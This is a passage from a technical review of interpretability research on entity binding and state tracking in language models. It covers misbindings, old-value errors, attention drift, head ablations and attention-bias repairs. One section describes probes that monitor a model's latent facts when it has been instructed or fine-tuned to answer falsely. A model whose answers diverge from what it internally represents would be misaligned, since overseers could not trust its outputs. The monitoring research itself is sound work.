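| Gemma3-12B | 83 of 768 | 1.00 | 0.91 | 0.38 |
| Llama3.2-3B | 42 of 672 | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.34 |
| Llama3.1-8B | 40 of 1,024 | 0.99 | 0.84 | 0.38 |

In the earlier pointer test, redirecting the dereferencers' attention raised the logit of "rabbit" by 6.79. Box R held the rabbit before the swap, so the edit pushed the model towards the answer it would give if it ignored the swap. A fault in these heads' attention would be enough to cause that error.

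Oh and Demberg then asked what makes the dereferencers attend to one place rather than another. They averaged these heads' queries at the final colon over 100 texts for each ID that the question required. The difference between two averages gives a direction that should change the requested ID from i to j:

Δ_Q(i → j) = μ_Q(j) − μ_Q(i)

They estimated a corresponding direction for the keys at the boxes and objects. In the example, the correct answer, the sock, has ID 1 and the rabbit has ID 0. Adding Δ_Q(1 → 0) to the query should shift attention to the rabbit. Exchanging the IDs in the keys instead should have the same effect, because the rabbit's key then has the ID that matches the query. Making both changes should return attention to the sock, because the altered query matches the sock's altered key.

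The table shows how much each edit changes two quantities. The first is the log ratio of attention to the wrong ID versus the right ID. The second is the wrong object's logit minus the right object's.

| Edit | Gemma2-9B, attention | Gemma2-9B, logits | Llama3.1-8B, attention | Llama3.1-8B, logits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random direction | −0.28 | 0.48 | 0.17 | 1.02 |
| Query | 2.66 | 4.25 | 0.18 | 0.83 |
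| Keys of boxes and objects | 2.08 | 3.51 | 1.20 | 2.92 |
| Keys of boxes only | 1.92 | 0.04 | 1.59 | −0.02 |
| Keys of objects only | 2.25 | 4.35 | 0.78 | 2.70 |
| Query and keys together | −0.12 | 1.57 | 0.98 | 1.05 |

In Gemma2-9B, shifting the query multiplied the attention ratio by about 14 (e^2.66). The logit difference moved by 4.25, about half of the model's usual margin, so the edit probably weakened the model's preference for the right answer more often than it reversed that preference. The combined edit removed the attention effect, as the matching account predicts, but some of the logit effect remained. Gemma3-12B showed the same pattern, but its effects were so small (0.26 for the query shift) that they add little support.

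The key and query shifts did not cancel in either Llama model. Shifting the keys moved attention, shifting the query hardly did, and shifting both still left attention on the wrong ID. Oh and Demberg conclude that Llama carries the binding mainly in its keys. This cannot be the whole explanation, because a head can attend to different places for different questions only if its query differs. The averaged query direction may have missed that difference, or other heads may make the selection. Oh and Demberg acknowledge that their method could miss binding information that is nonlinear or shared across several subspaces.

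In both families, changing only the boxes' keys shifted a lot of attention but did not change the answer, whereas changing the objects' keys changed both. A head can evidently attend to the wrong box without causing a wrong answer.

### When the order of operations matters

All of these results are for a single swap that affects the answer. With more swaps, the model has to combine them in the right order. If the text swaps R with S and then S with T, Box R ends up with the sock. In the opposite order, the same swaps leave it with the toy. A model that collects both swaps in parallel at the last token, without keeping track of which came first, cannot distinguish the two texts.

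This may be why models have trouble with longer histories. When gemma-4-26b had to answer immediately in Dai and Fan's tests, it lost track of the objects when there were three or more swaps. It could still report the last swap and use a state given in the text, so the individual facts were available but the model failed to combine them.

Transformers can learn to track bindings as they change. Li, Guo and Andreas (2025), in *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, trained GPT-2 and Pythia models on sequences of 100 permutations of three or five objects. Some models started from scratch and others from pretrained weights. After each permutation, the model had to output the current arrangement.

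A step-by-step simulation would need one layer per permutation, and the researchers found no sign of it. Many models had learned an associative algorithm, which relies on the fact that the grouping of permutations doesn't matter as long as their order stays the same:

a₀a₁a₂a₃ = (a₀a₁)(a₂a₃)

The first layer combines neighbouring pairs of permutations, the second combines pairs of pairs, and so on. After l layers, each position holds the combined effect of the last 2^l permutations, so a sequence of 100 needs only seven layers. In the intermediate layers, the model stores rules for turning an earlier arrangement into a later one, much like Oh and Demberg's ρ, rather than the arrangements themselves.

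Other models first computed parity, meaning whether the sequence amounts to an even or an odd number of swaps. Parity rules out half of the possible arrangements, and the models then used an associative procedure to select one from the rest. These models generally generalized less well to sequences longer than those in training. Beyond a certain length, they still got the parity right but not the arrangement. Swapping just two objects would change the parity, so these wrong arrangements have at least three objects in the wrong place.

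Li and colleagues leave open whether models use either algorithm for situations described in ordinary language. Tang and colleagues suspect that they mostly don't, because an operation like "Remove the bell from Box B" names the object, so a model can often answer correctly by finding the relevant mentions. A permutation in the training sequences doesn't name an object, so the model has to compute its effect.

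The training signal also differs, because Li and colleagues' models received the correct state after every step, which normal text rarely provides. In *Learning State-Tracking from Code Using Linear RNNs* (2026), transformers learned to track permutations in code traces only with such dense supervision, and their accuracy fell as the state appeared less often in the traces. Drożdż and Heilbron point out that nobody has tested which of these mechanisms models use in natural stories like theirs about tidying a room.

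### Chains of variables and the first-line shortcut

A small model trained on programs updates its stored values as it processes each program. Wu, Geiger and Millière (2025), in *How Do Transformers Learn Variable Binding in Symbolic Programs?*, trained a transformer with 37.8 million parameters from scratch on programs of 16 assignments. Each assignment sets a variable to a digit or to another variable, as in "b = 8", "q = b" and "z = q", and the model must give the value of the variable named on the last line. Finding that value can take up to four steps through a chain of assignments, and other chains in the program are distractors.

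The trained model got more than 99.9 per cent of new programs right. To trace how it did this, the researchers changed the digit at the start of a chain and copied the resulting states into the original run. In the middle layers, the digit moved along the chain, from "8" to the "b" in the next line and then to the "q" after it. One head, the third in layer 8, handled both the second and the third step. These lines come before the question and cannot depend on it, so the model must have computed their values before the question specified a variable.

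Even so, linear probes at the ends of lines recovered only 30.9 per cent of the variables' values and 8.9 per cent of complete program states. Poor probe results for the whole scene therefore don't prove that a model does all the work only when it reaches the question. The model may store each value at its own line, where a probe for the whole scene won't find it. For the boxes task, Tang and colleagues' probes inside the operations make this less likely, but those probes could detect only linear signals.

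Before reaching this solution, the model first learned only that the answer is a digit, which gave it 12 per cent accuracy. Its accuracy then jumped to 56 per cent when it began favouring the digit in the first line or, failing that, the second. This often worked because long chains tend to start early in the program. When it failed, the model gave a digit from another variable's chain, a misbinding that involves no lookup of the queried variable.

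The general mechanism came later and did not replace the first-line shortcut. When the answer was in the first line, the finished model still moved the digit directly to the final position in an early layer. Wu and colleagues tested programs of 2 to 25 lines. When the answer was in the second line or later, accuracy stayed high at every length, and the model could follow chains of up to 13 steps if they started beyond the first two lines. The model had learned first-line answers first, but the shortcut made its accuracy on them drop sharply for programs shorter than 14 lines or longer than 17.

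## Why models return an old value of the right entity

In an old-value error, unlike a misbinding, the model has found the right entity. Suppose a text reads, "Box A holds the coin. Box B holds the bell. Box B now holds the drum," and then asks about Box B. A pointer to Box B rules out the coin but matches both statements about Box B. To choose the drum over the bell, the model also needs a signal for which statement came later.

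Most of the experiments below repeatedly assign new values to the same variable, which avoids the overlap with misbindings that moves and swaps create.

### Which old value comes back

Wang and Sun (2025), in *Unable to Forget*, adapted a test of proactive interference, the tendency of earlier learning to disrupt the recall of something newer. They gave models a stream of randomly ordered updates to 46 variables, with names such as "visual art" and "landform". Each variable received between 3 and 400 values, and the model then had to report each variable's last value. Accuracy fell roughly linearly with the logarithm of the number of values, so each doubling lowered accuracy by a similar number of percentage points. Accuracy fell more slowly in larger models.

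With few updates, most wrong answers were values from just before the last update. As updates accumulated, the errors spread to much older values, and a few were words that had never appeared in the stream. With the most updates, these words became common, and many of the other errors were values from the beginning of a variable's history.

Wang and Sun also kept the stream the same length and asked about fewer of the 46 variables. Llama 4 Maverick was almost always right when it reported two variables, but less than 5 per cent of its answers were right when it reported all 46. The length of the stream therefore can't explain the failures. But a model that reports 46 values also has to keep its place in a long answer, so returning old values may not account for the whole decline in accuracy.

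In *LLMs Remember First, Forget Last*, Chattaraj and Raj (2026) used a similar stream and asked 39 models for either the first or the latest value of each variable. With three values per variable, average accuracy was 94 per cent on both questions. With 300, it was 25 per cent for first values and 3 per cent for latest values. When models got the latest value wrong, 56.1 per cent of their errors were old values of the right variable, 42.5 per cent were failures to give a value, and only 0.7 per cent were misbindings.

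Chattaraj and Raj also measured the position of the old values that models returned, on a scale from 0 (earliest) to 1 (latest). With three values per variable the average was 0.12, and it moved towards the middle as the number of values grew. They conclude that early values intrude because attention favours early tokens, though they did not test this inside any model. The behavioural evidence is also less clear than it looks. They report that 14 per cent of intrusions returned the very first value, but with only two old values, an average of 0.12 would require most intrusions to do so. The two figures presumably use different denominators. Random choice among the old values would also produce an average near the middle.

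Guo, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *When Context Changes*, found the opposite preference. In their simplest test, a text assigns several numbers in turn to one variable, with unrelated lines in between, and the model must give the current one. Across texts of 20, 40 and 80 lines, Qwen2.5-7B was right in 82 per cent of cases with two old values, 62 per cent with four and 45 per cent with eight. It was nearly perfect on texts of the same length that assigned the variable only once. Of its 333 wrong answers, 331 were old values of the right variable, and the other two were other values from the text.

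| Old values in the text | Old-value errors | Share that gave the latest old value | Share expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 54 | 100 | 50 |
| 4 | 113 | 81 | 25 |
| 8 | 164 | 44 | 12.5 |

The model never returned the first value. Larger models stayed accurate through more updates, but with 64 old values in 320 lines, Qwen2.5-72B, Llama-3.1-70B and GPT-4o still returned an old value in 11, 16 and 7 of 50 texts, respectively. In 43 to 64 per cent of these errors, the model returned the most recent old value. In a harder test, an identifier changed 256 times over a long conversation. Even when GPT-4o could write a sentence of reasoning first, it gave an old identifier in 32 of 36 cases, while the reasoning models GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro made no errors.

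### Comparing the protocols

The findings conflict most for texts with exactly two old values. Chattaraj and Raj's average suggests that most intrusions were the first value, whereas Qwen2.5-7B gave the second value in all 54 of its errors. The three studies differ in several ways.

| | Wang and Sun | Chattaraj and Raj | Guo and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variables with updates | 46 | 46 | 1 |
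| Values per variable | 3–400 | 3–300 | 3–65 |
| Order of the text | random mix | first value of every variable, then a random mix | assignments among unrelated lines |
| Typical error, few updates | value just before the last | early value | latest old value |
| Typical error, many updates | earliest or invented value | average near the middle | latest old value, less strongly |

The number of variables can't be the whole explanation, because Wang and Sun also used 46 and found that wrong answers after few updates were values from just before the last one. One possible cause is that Chattaraj and Raj's stream opens with a list of one value for each variable, which may make the first values stand out. Another is the choice of models. Average accuracy with three values was 94 per cent, so a few weak models may have made most of the errors behind the 0.12 average. Giving the same models streams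 with and without the opening list could test both explanations.

Other results confirm how much the format matters. In *Attention Deficits in Language Models*, Karim, Sheaib and colleagues (2026) gave a variable three values, separated them with hundreds of tokens of filler, and asked for the first. Models with two to three billion parameters were biased towards recent values, and all of them eventually failed as the filler grew. By contrast, the models in Chattaraj and Raj's study recalled an average of 96 per cent of first values even when each variable had 50 values.

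Models' accuracy in returning the latest value varies just as widely. *Compress and Forget* (Shahrabi-Farahani and Rahmati, 2026) used short texts that repeatedly change one attribute of a person, such as a mood or a favourite animal. Qwen2.5-7B was right in 81 per cent of cases after 64 values, compared with 45 per cent after only nine values in Guo and colleagues' texts. The number of updates alone is therefore a poor predictor of how often a model will fail.

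### Identity against recency

To find out why models return an old value, Guo and colleagues wrote 1,200 dialogues in which a user changes preferences for music, food and ways of learning. The current value was always far from the question. In half the dialogues, the user repeated the most recent old value near the question. The researchers also varied how close to the question the user updated a different preference.

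With the second mention, Qwen2.5-7B gave an old value in 75.5 to 94.5 per cent of dialogues, even when the user had updated another preference more recently. When the second mention was absent and the other preference was updated two turns before the question, old-value errors (16.0 per cent) and misbindings (16.5 per cent) were about equally common. Whether a value belongs to the right variable therefore seems to affect the answer more than how recent the value is, but recency can cause misbindings when no old value is nearby.

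Much of the first effect came from ambiguous wording. For instance, the user said, "I am still thinking about visual when I compare options," which a reader could take as a change of mind. When the user described the old value as an earlier choice that was no longer current, Qwen's rate of old-value answers fell from 84.8 to 25.5 per cent, and GPT-4o's fell from 19.0 per cent to zero.

A cleaner test kept every message the same and changed only where this explicitly outdated mention appeared. Moving it close to the question raised Qwen's rate of old-value answers from 14.8 to 36.7 per cent. GPT-4o gave no old values wherever the mention appeared. In a set of more varied dialogues, Qwen's rate rose by only 6 percentage points, and Llama-3.1-8B's did not rise. Placement can cause old-value errors in some models but not all.

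Guo and colleagues also tried to predict each answer from one linear score for identity and another for recency. The identity score alone predicted 79.2 per cent of Qwen's answers, but the two scores combined predicted only 43.0 per cent. Either the two signals don't simply add up inside the model, or the scores were poor measures of them.

A model may learn to pick the rarest value rather than the newest, because in ordinary text the newest value is often also the one that appears least. In *Shortcut Before Circuit*, Liao and Liang (2026) trained 75 small transformers on texts where the two rules always agreed, and all of them reached at least 99.9 per cent accuracy. Liao and Liang then edited the texts so that the newest value was the most frequent one. In one training set-up, models that differed only in their random seed shifted towards the rarer, outdated value in 10, 48 and 98 per cent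 of texts. High accuracy therefore doesn't show which rule a model has learned. Qwen2.5-7B doesn't seem to follow the rarity rule in the preference dialogues, since repeating an old value made the model more likely to return it.

### Attention drift

Guo and colleagues use the term attention drift for a shift of attention from the current value to old ones. For each head at the position where the model answers, they add up the attention to all old assignments, A_old, and to the current assignment, A_current. The old-value share is

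ρ_old = A_old / (A_old + A_current)

They averaged this share over heads and adjusted it for the length of the text. In Qwen2.5-7B it was 19.4 percentage points higher (95 per cent interval 17.9 to 21.0) on the 589 dialogues with old-value answers than on the 471 with correct ones. The difference was largest in the late layers. In Llama-3.1-8B the difference was only 1.2 points (95 per cent interval −0.5 to 2.8), although Llama made slightly more old-value errors than Qwen. In both models, a linear probe could usually still recover the current value when the model answered wrongly.

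The researchers also compared dialogues that contained a conflicting update with dialogues of the same length that didn't. In five models, the conflict moved attention towards the old value even when the model then answered correctly, so some drift is normal after an update. The evidence that the amount of drift separates wrong answers from right ones is clear only in Qwen.

An old value can also influence the answer without receiving attention from the final position. *Language Models Keep Abandoned Analyses* (Ding, 2026) used corrections such as "The meeting is on Thursday. Correction: The meeting is on Monday." In the control text, the first sentence was about a dinner instead of the meeting. In eight of nine models, the odds of the old value relative to the correct one were about 1.8 to 10 times as high as in the control.

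Ding then blocked particular attention routes. In six models, the old value still influenced the answer when only the answer position was blocked from attending to the old statement, but not when every later position was blocked. The old value had apparently reached the answer by way of later words, among them those of the correction. Blocking only the direct route from the old statement to the answer halved or removed the effect in three models: Llama-3.1-70B and the 7- and 32-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5. Measuring the old-value share at the answer position would miss most of the influence in the first six models. An indirect route may be one reason Llama-3.1-8B shows no clear gap, but the two studies used different texts and nobody has tested this explanation.

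### Repairing a failed run

The difference in Qwen's attention is a correlation, so Guo and colleagues also edited 120 texts from the overwrite test that Qwen2.5-7B had answered with an old value. They renamed the variable in the earlier assignments. In the box example, "Box B holds the bell" would become "Box F holds the bell". The values and their positions stayed the same, but the drum was now the only value assigned to Box B, and the model answered correctly.

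They then copied one component at a time from the successful run into the failed one and measured the current value's score minus the old value's. Recovery is the percentage of the difference between the two runs on this measure that copying a component restores. Negative recovery means that copying the component shifted the scores further toward the old value.

| Component replaced in Qwen2.5-7B | Average recovery |
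|---|---|
| Hidden states, early and middle layers | −0.5 |
| Hidden states, late layers | 78.1 |
| Attention keys of the old assignments | 49.2 |
| Attention key of the current assignment | −21.3 |
| Attention keys of all assignments | 11.1 |
| Query at the final position | 11.2 |

The result for late hidden states, like any late repair, is weak evidence about the cause. The attention keys, which hold the addresses, are more informative. Replacing only the keys of the old assignments closed about half of the gap, so the model evidently returns old values partly because their addresses still match a question about the variable. Replacing the current assignment's key made things worse, which suggests that this key matched the question less strongly in the successful run, where no other key competed with it.

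Guo and colleagues used the much smaller Pythia-160M to identify individual heads. On texts with four old values, the model answered 466 of 648 questions correctly and gave an old value for 142. They ranked its 144 heads on one set of text pairs and tested the ranking on another. Replacing the outputs of 12 heads produced 81 per cent of the change they got by replacing all of them.

The next table shows two of the most important heads, both in layer 8. The attention margin is the current assignment's attention score minus the highest score of any old assignment. The copying margin measures how strongly the content the head would copy from the current assignment favours the right word.

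| Head | Measure | Correct answers | Old-value answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Head 10 | attention margin | 1.70 | −0.26 |
| | attention to the current value | 0.75 | 0.40 |
| | copying margin | 0.67 | 0.64 |
| Head 2 | attention margin | 1.86 | −6.31 |
| | attention to the current value | 0.57 | 0.08 |
| | copying margin | 0.20 | 0.18 |

When the model answers with an old value, both heads attend less to the current one, but what they would copy from it hardly changes. The error therefore comes from where the heads attend. Position transmitters and value fetchers in Llama-7B similarly separate locating a value from copying it, although the lists used to study them had no older values competing with current ones.

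To test whether such heads cause wrong answers, the researchers removed the heads that their ranking had linked to old values. This corrected 38.4 per cent of 73 old-value errors not used in the ranking. Removing random heads from the same layers corrected 8.7 per cent on average. These estimates are rough: the 95 per cent interval for the selected heads is 27 to 49 per cent, and results for the random sets ranged from about 1 to 30 per cent. Most of the errors remained, so these heads are only part of the cause. Removing heads that favour the current value caused hardly more old-value errors than removing random ones (4 against 3 per cent).

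The fault in head 2 begins earlier in the network. Guo and colleagues replaced the inputs that 12 earlier components, mostly heads in layers 3 to 7, supply to head 2's attention keys. This recovered 86 per cent of the difference in attention scores and 75 per cent of the difference in final answer scores, compared with 4 and 6 per cent for random inputs. These components therefore affect which assignment matches the query, but the experiment doesn't show whether they encode the order of the assignments. For head 10, Guo and colleagues couldn't separate the effects of the query from those of the keys.

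### When the error develops

The error could arise when the model reads the update or later. To find out which, Guo and colleagues cut each conversation short at several points and added the question there. Of 121 old-value errors in Pythia-160M, 39 were present immediately after the update. In the other 82, the model favoured the current value at that point and switched to the old one after reading more of the conversation.

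They then repaired the update by copying its attention key from a successful run. When the question came immediately after the update, this corrected 93 per cent of the errors. When the model first processed the rest of the conversation, which mentioned the old value again, the same repair corrected only 9 per cent. Copying the query instead corrected 77 and 6 per cent, respectively. Repairing the key or query is therefore not enough, because later text can still lead the model to return the old value. This fits Ding's finding that later positions can carry the old value to the answer, though the larger models made too few errors in this test for the same analysis.

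### How old values add up

Guo and colleagues use a simplified model to explain why additional old values make errors more likely. It has one attention layer, and the probability of each answer equals the share of attention on its assignment. If the current value has the attention score s_c and the k old values have scores s_1 to s_k, then

P(current) = exp(s_c/T) / (exp(s_c/T) + Σ_j exp(s_j/T))

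where T is the softmax temperature. Suppose that all old values have the same score μ and the current value's score is higher by Δ, so s_c = μ + Δ. The sum over old values is then k · exp(μ/T). Dividing the top and bottom of the fraction by exp((μ + Δ)/T) gives

P(current) = 1 / (1 + k · exp(−Δ/T))

With Δ/T = 2, the probability of the current value is about 88 per cent with one old value, 48 per cent with eight and 10 per cent with 64. The current value's score is the same in all three cases, so the drop is not due to lost information. To keep the probability constant, Δ/T would have to grow with the logarithm of k, the number of old values.

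For two, four and eight old values, the formula with Δ/T = 2 gives 79, 65 and 48 per cent, close to the 82, 62 and 45 per cent that Qwen2.5-7B achieved in the overwrite test. But the formula does not explain which errors the model makes. It gives all old values equal scores, which would make them equally likely to be returned, whereas Qwen returns the most recent old value more often than the others.

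A second problem is that a model following the formula exactly would never be wrong in the overwrite test. Even with 64 old values, the current value is still about seven times as likely as any single old one, and the models always gave their most probable answer. The explanation works better if scores vary from one text to the next, because each additional old value is then another chance for one to score higher than the current value.

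An old value can score higher than the current one even when the current one is closer to the question. When a model encodes position by rotating queries and keys, each component of the attention score rises and falls with distance. Suppose a component has a period of ten tokens, so that its score at distance d is cos(2πd/10), and the softmax temperature T is 1. A current value at distance 1 scores 0.81 and an old value at distance 5 scores −1, so the odds favour the current value by about 6 to 1. If both are five tokens further away, the scores become −0.81 and 1, and the odds are reversed. Real heads combine many such components and can learn to favour recent tokens, but this way of encoding position does not by itself ensure that they will.

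If the current value often scores only slightly higher than an old one, small disturbances to the model should cause more old-value errors. Shahrabi-Farahani and Rahmati tested the effect of storing the weights in 4 bits instead of 16, a common way to save memory. When there were many updates, this reduced accuracy by 13 points in Qwen2.5-7B, 7 in Mistral-7B and 8 in Phi-3.5-mini. The share of trials with an old-value error rose from 21.5 to 24.6 per cent. Accuracy fell for words such as moods and animals but not for numbers, so a general loss of precision doesn't fully explain the drop.

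### Redirecting attention

Telling a model to forget old values does little to stop it from returning them. When Wang and Sun inserted requests to ignore all previous updates to a variable, accuracy rose by less than 10 points at 100 updates, and errors clustered around values from just before the request. They got better results by inserting a fake exchange in which the user asks for the current values, the assistant answers, and the user announces a new list. With this exchange, Gemini 2.0 Flash performed as well after 150 updates as it normally did after 30 to 45. But the exchange weakens the influence of everything before it, including information the model may still need.

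Guo and colleagues instead changed attention directly, without retraining the model. In selected heads at the final position, they added a bias β to the attention scores of the current value and subtracted it from those of the old values. This raises the log ratio of attention between the two by 2β. In the adaptive version, if the ratio is δ and the target is m, the bias is

β = min(8, max(0, (m − δ)/2))

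so texts that already have a sufficient ratio stay unchanged. The fixed version uses the same β for every text. The researchers chose the heads and settings on 240 of the preference dialogues and tested them on the other 960. For comparison, they also tried a reminder, which states the current value just before the question.

| Model | Bias | Original accuracy | With redirected attention | With reminder | Old-value errors corrected |
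|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | adaptive | 16.5 | 95.2 | 99.3 | 678 of 711 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | adaptive | 27.7 | 93.1 | 68.9 | 514 of 541 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | adaptive | 41.7 | 88.6 | 65.4 | 395 of 467 |
| Mistral-7B | adaptive | 5.4 | 81.4 | 98.4 | 564 of 674 |
| Gemma-2-9B | adaptive | 47.1 | 91.9 | 82.8 | 407 of 455 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | fixed | 37.6 | 68.9 | 88.0 | 208 of 487 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | fixed | 40.5 | 41.7 | 98.5 | 13 of 491 |

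Every model kept at least 98 per cent of its originally correct answers. Biasing random heads or random positions didn't produce comparable gains, and reversing the bias lowered accuracy. So in most of these models, attention at the final position is enough to control which value the model gives.

The method corrected fewer than 3 per cent of old-value errors in Qwen2.5-14B. This may be due more to the set-up than to the model. The researchers applied a fixed bias to only eight heads, chosen because their attention differed between right and wrong answers. For the adaptive version, they chose up to 32 heads according to how strongly changing each one would affect the answer. Xu's results on attention sinks showed that heads with an informative attention pattern need not be the ones that affect the answer. Still, an earlier attempt on Qwen2.5-1.5B also did no better than using random heads,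 so the method doesn't work everywhere.

Strongly redirecting attention towards the current value can apparently correct an error that began elsewhere, so a successful repair doesn't show that attention caused the error. In Llama-3.1-8B, redirecting attention corrected 85 per cent of old-value errors, even though the share of attention on the old value didn't distinguish errors from correct answers.

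The method also isn't a general remedy, because it needs a parser to find the current and old values in the text. The parser relies on a fixed list of variables and values and on known phrases for updates, and Guo and colleagues acknowledge that it could answer the question by itself. The test dialogues used the same vocabulary and templates as the dialogues used to choose the heads, so it is unclear how well those heads would work on other texts.

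*Learning to Forget* (Xie, 2026) proposes a learned alternative called SleepGate. It computes a signature for what each stored entry is about and marks an entry as outdated if a later one has a similar signature. A small network then gives each entry a retention score r between 0 and 1, and the model adds 5 · ln(r) to the entry's attention score. If r = 0.01, this lowers the attention score by about 23, which removes nearly all attention to the entry.

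In a transformer with 793,000 parameters, SleepGate reached 99.5 per cent accuracy after five updates and 97.0 per cent after ten. The same network with ordinary attention stayed below 18 per cent at every number of updates. Pretrained models are far more accurate than the ordinary network after a few updates, so the comparison doesn't show how much they would gain from such a gate.

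## When the correct attribute can be read inside the model but another is given

If a text says the bell is in Box B but a model answers "coin", the model may have lost the binding between the bell and the box, or it may have kept the binding and failed to use it. The model would have to recover a lost binding from the text, but correcting a failure to use one might only require a change when it answers. Researchers distinguish these cases by decoding bindings from the model's internal states and comparing them with its answers.

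### Decoding facts from the tags

*Monitoring Latent World States in Language Models with Propositional Probes* (Feng, Russell and Steinhardt, 2024) describes a decoder built on binding IDs. If a text says that Greg is a nurse and Laura is a physicist, the decoder should output WorksAs(Greg, nurse) and WorksAs(Laura, physicist). It uses only the internal states of Tulu-2-13b, an instruction-tuned version of Llama 2.

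Linear probes first label each token as a particular name, country, occupation or food, or as none of these. The decoder then has to match each attribute with a name, so it needs to compare their tags and ignore the words. Earlier work had measured only differences between tags of the same kind, such as Δ_A(1), which doesn't show how the tag on a name relates to the tag on an attribute. Feng and colleagues assumed that a matrix H links the two, so that

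b_E(k)ᵀ H b_A(j)

is large when k = j and small otherwise. They estimated H in four steps:

1. They took a text about two people and moved the tags of both names to a midpoint, and the tags of both attributes to another. The model could then only guess, with a probability of 0.5 for the right attribute.
2. They added a small vector x to the first name's state and subtracted it from the second's. They did the same for the attributes with a vector y.
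3. They measured F(x, y), the probability of the right attribute, averaged over questions about the two people.
4. They computed H as the mixed second derivative ∂²F/∂x∂y.

They needed the mixed derivative because neither change helps by itself. If the names have different tags but the attributes still share one, the model has nothing to match. A singular value decomposition, H = USVᵀ, then ranks directions by how strongly they affect binding, and the top 50 of the model's 5,120 dimensions form the binding subspace. For two states z_s and z_t, the decoder computes the similarity

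d(z_s, z_t) = z_sᵀ U S² Uᵀ z_t

using only those 50 dimensions, and assigns each attribute to the name with the highest similarity.

In texts about three people, swapping this part of the state between two names was enough to swap their attributes. This worked even for the third person, although the part had been estimated from texts about two people. Swapping random subspaces failed at every size tested. But the similarity score did not clearly separate the second person from the third, and Feng and colleagues suspect that their method is too noisy for more than two people.

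### Correct facts behind wrong answers

The decoder is most informative when something makes the model answer wrongly. In one setting, the text begins with the instruction "Always answer the opposite." The table compares facts from the decoder with facts from the model's own answers to questions. The score is the number of facts that appear in both the output and the true list, divided by the number that appear in either. Each text contains six facts, so an output with four right and two wrong scores 0.5.

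| Text | Answers | Decoder | Answers, with instruction | Decoder, with instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Template sentences | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.49 | 0.99 |
| Short stories | 0.98 | 0.90 | 0.48 | 0.90 |
| Stories in Spanish | 0.78 | 0.78 | 0.51 | 0.76 |

The instruction comes before the facts, so it could have changed how the model stored them. It hardly did, so the errors must have arisen later.

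Feng and colleagues also fine-tuned the model to give wrong answers to questions about Spanish texts. Its answers then scored 0.00, while the decoder scored 0.68, down from 0.78. The third setting tested gender bias with texts that stated the gender and occupation of two people. The model answered less accurately when these went against the stereotype. The decoder showed the same bias, but less strongly, so the stereotype seems to affect both how the model binds the words and how it then answers.

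These results show that a model can store a binding correctly and still give a different attribute. They are weaker evidence about ordinary lookup errors, because in two of the settings the experimenters had instructed or trained the model to be wrong. A model may need the right fact in order to give the opposite answer.

### Errors that models make on their own

In *Legible Failures*, Ravulapalli and colleagues studied naturally occurring errors. Each text pairs eight nouns with eight action words, called tasks, followed by 64 random tokens and a question about one noun's task. A linear probe reads the residual stream at the last token of the question and picks one of 25 possible tasks. The researchers used one third of 600 texts to train the probe, another third to choose its layer, and the rest to test it. They tested 16 models with 410 million to 14 billion parameters, but two of the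 models made too few errors to measure.

On questions that the other 14 models got wrong, the probe's accuracy averaged 19.6 percentage points above the 12.5 per cent expected from guessing among the eight tasks in the text (95 per cent interval 10.1 to 29.6). Accuracy ranged from 8 per cent in Pythia-410M to 65 per cent in OPT-1.3B, with a median of 29 per cent, and exceeded 50 per cent in only four models. Some of the probe's correct answers may also have come by chance. If it picked at random among the eight tasks whenever it could not decode the binding, an accuracy of 29 per cent would mean that it had decoded the binding in about 19 per cent of the failures.

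When models did better on the task, a probe also tended to recover the correct answer from a larger share of their errors. Ravulapalli and Chadha (2026), in *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training*, report that a probe recovered the correct answer in 73 per cent of the errors made by gpt-oss-20b, a larger model. The low median may therefore partly reflect the small size of the models in the main study.

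A probe could also score well by picking the most recent task, or one that stands out for another reason, without reading any binding. To test this, Ravulapalli and colleagues kept the list fixed and asked about each of its eight nouns in turn. A probe whose output didn't depend on the question would be right one time in eight. The probes beat this figure in 15 of 16 models, by 37.1 points on average, so their output does depend on the question. This control seems to include both right and wrong answers, because it covers the two models with hardly any errors, so it is less direct evidence about the failures.

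The pairs are new in every text, so the probe can find the right word at the question's last token only if attention has carried it there. A successful probe therefore shows that the lookup worked at least in part, and that the error comes from a weak copy or from whatever outweighed it. If the probe fails, the binding may still be intact in the list, because a lookup head that attended entirely to the wrong noun's task would not carry the right task to the last token. Many of the undecoded failures could thus be lookup errors in the strictest sense, and a probe at this position cannot distinguish them from lost bindings.

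Comparing the probe's prediction with the model's answer can help flag errors. Ravulapalli and colleagues scored each answer by the probe's confidence, making the score negative when the probe disagreed with the model. This score separated right from wrong answers better than the model's own confidence, by 0.079 AUROC. It did not clearly beat the entropy of the model's output probabilities, which requires no probe.

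### Values that have changed

Whether a probe can read the correct attribute may depend on the kind of binding. When a later instruction overwrote a pair, a probe on Pythia-1.4B identified the correct attribute in only 30.7 per cent of the model's failures. When a pair held only inside a stated region, the figure was 28.4 per cent. Ravulapalli and colleagues describe both figures as close to the guessing baseline. Stating the overwriting rule in the prompt did not help the model.

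Guo and colleagues found the opposite in larger models. They trained probes on the final-layer state in their preference dialogues, with 21 possible values. When the models returned an old value, the probes gave the current one an average probability of 84.8 per cent in Qwen2.5-7B and 82.2 per cent in Llama-3.1-8B, compared with between 3.2 and 6.4 per cent with shuffled labels. The current value was just as readable when the models named a value of a different preference (86.5 and 86.3 per cent), so the result also holds for misbindings. The probabilities in these failed runs were about 7 points lower than for correct answers, so the current value was slightly less readable when the models failed.

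Model size could explain some of the disagreement. In the much smaller Pythia-160M, Guo and colleagues measured a probability of 0.81 for the current value just after the update and 0.35 at the final question. Shuffled labels gave up to about 0.22. The small model apparently loses much of the update as it reads on. The tasks also differ a lot, and running both tasks on the same models would show which difference matters.

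### Distance and decoys

Karim and colleagues made the lookup harder by adding long stretches of filler that repeated a competing word 12 times. One task assigns a word to each of two keys and asks for the first key's word. The other assigns three words in turn to a single key and asks for the first word assigned. They trained linear probes on the last position of Qwen2.5-3B and tested them on cases where the model had named a wrong candidate. All results are percentages.

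| Task | Filler tokens | Model's accuracy | Probe, middle layer | Probe, final layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two keys | 256 | 20.0 | 8.3 | 73.9 |
| Two keys | 512 | 0.0 | 2.9 | 39.0 |
| One key, three words | 256 | 6.9 | 4.0 | 35.4 |
| One key, three words | 512 | 0.0 | 2.0 | 12.4 |

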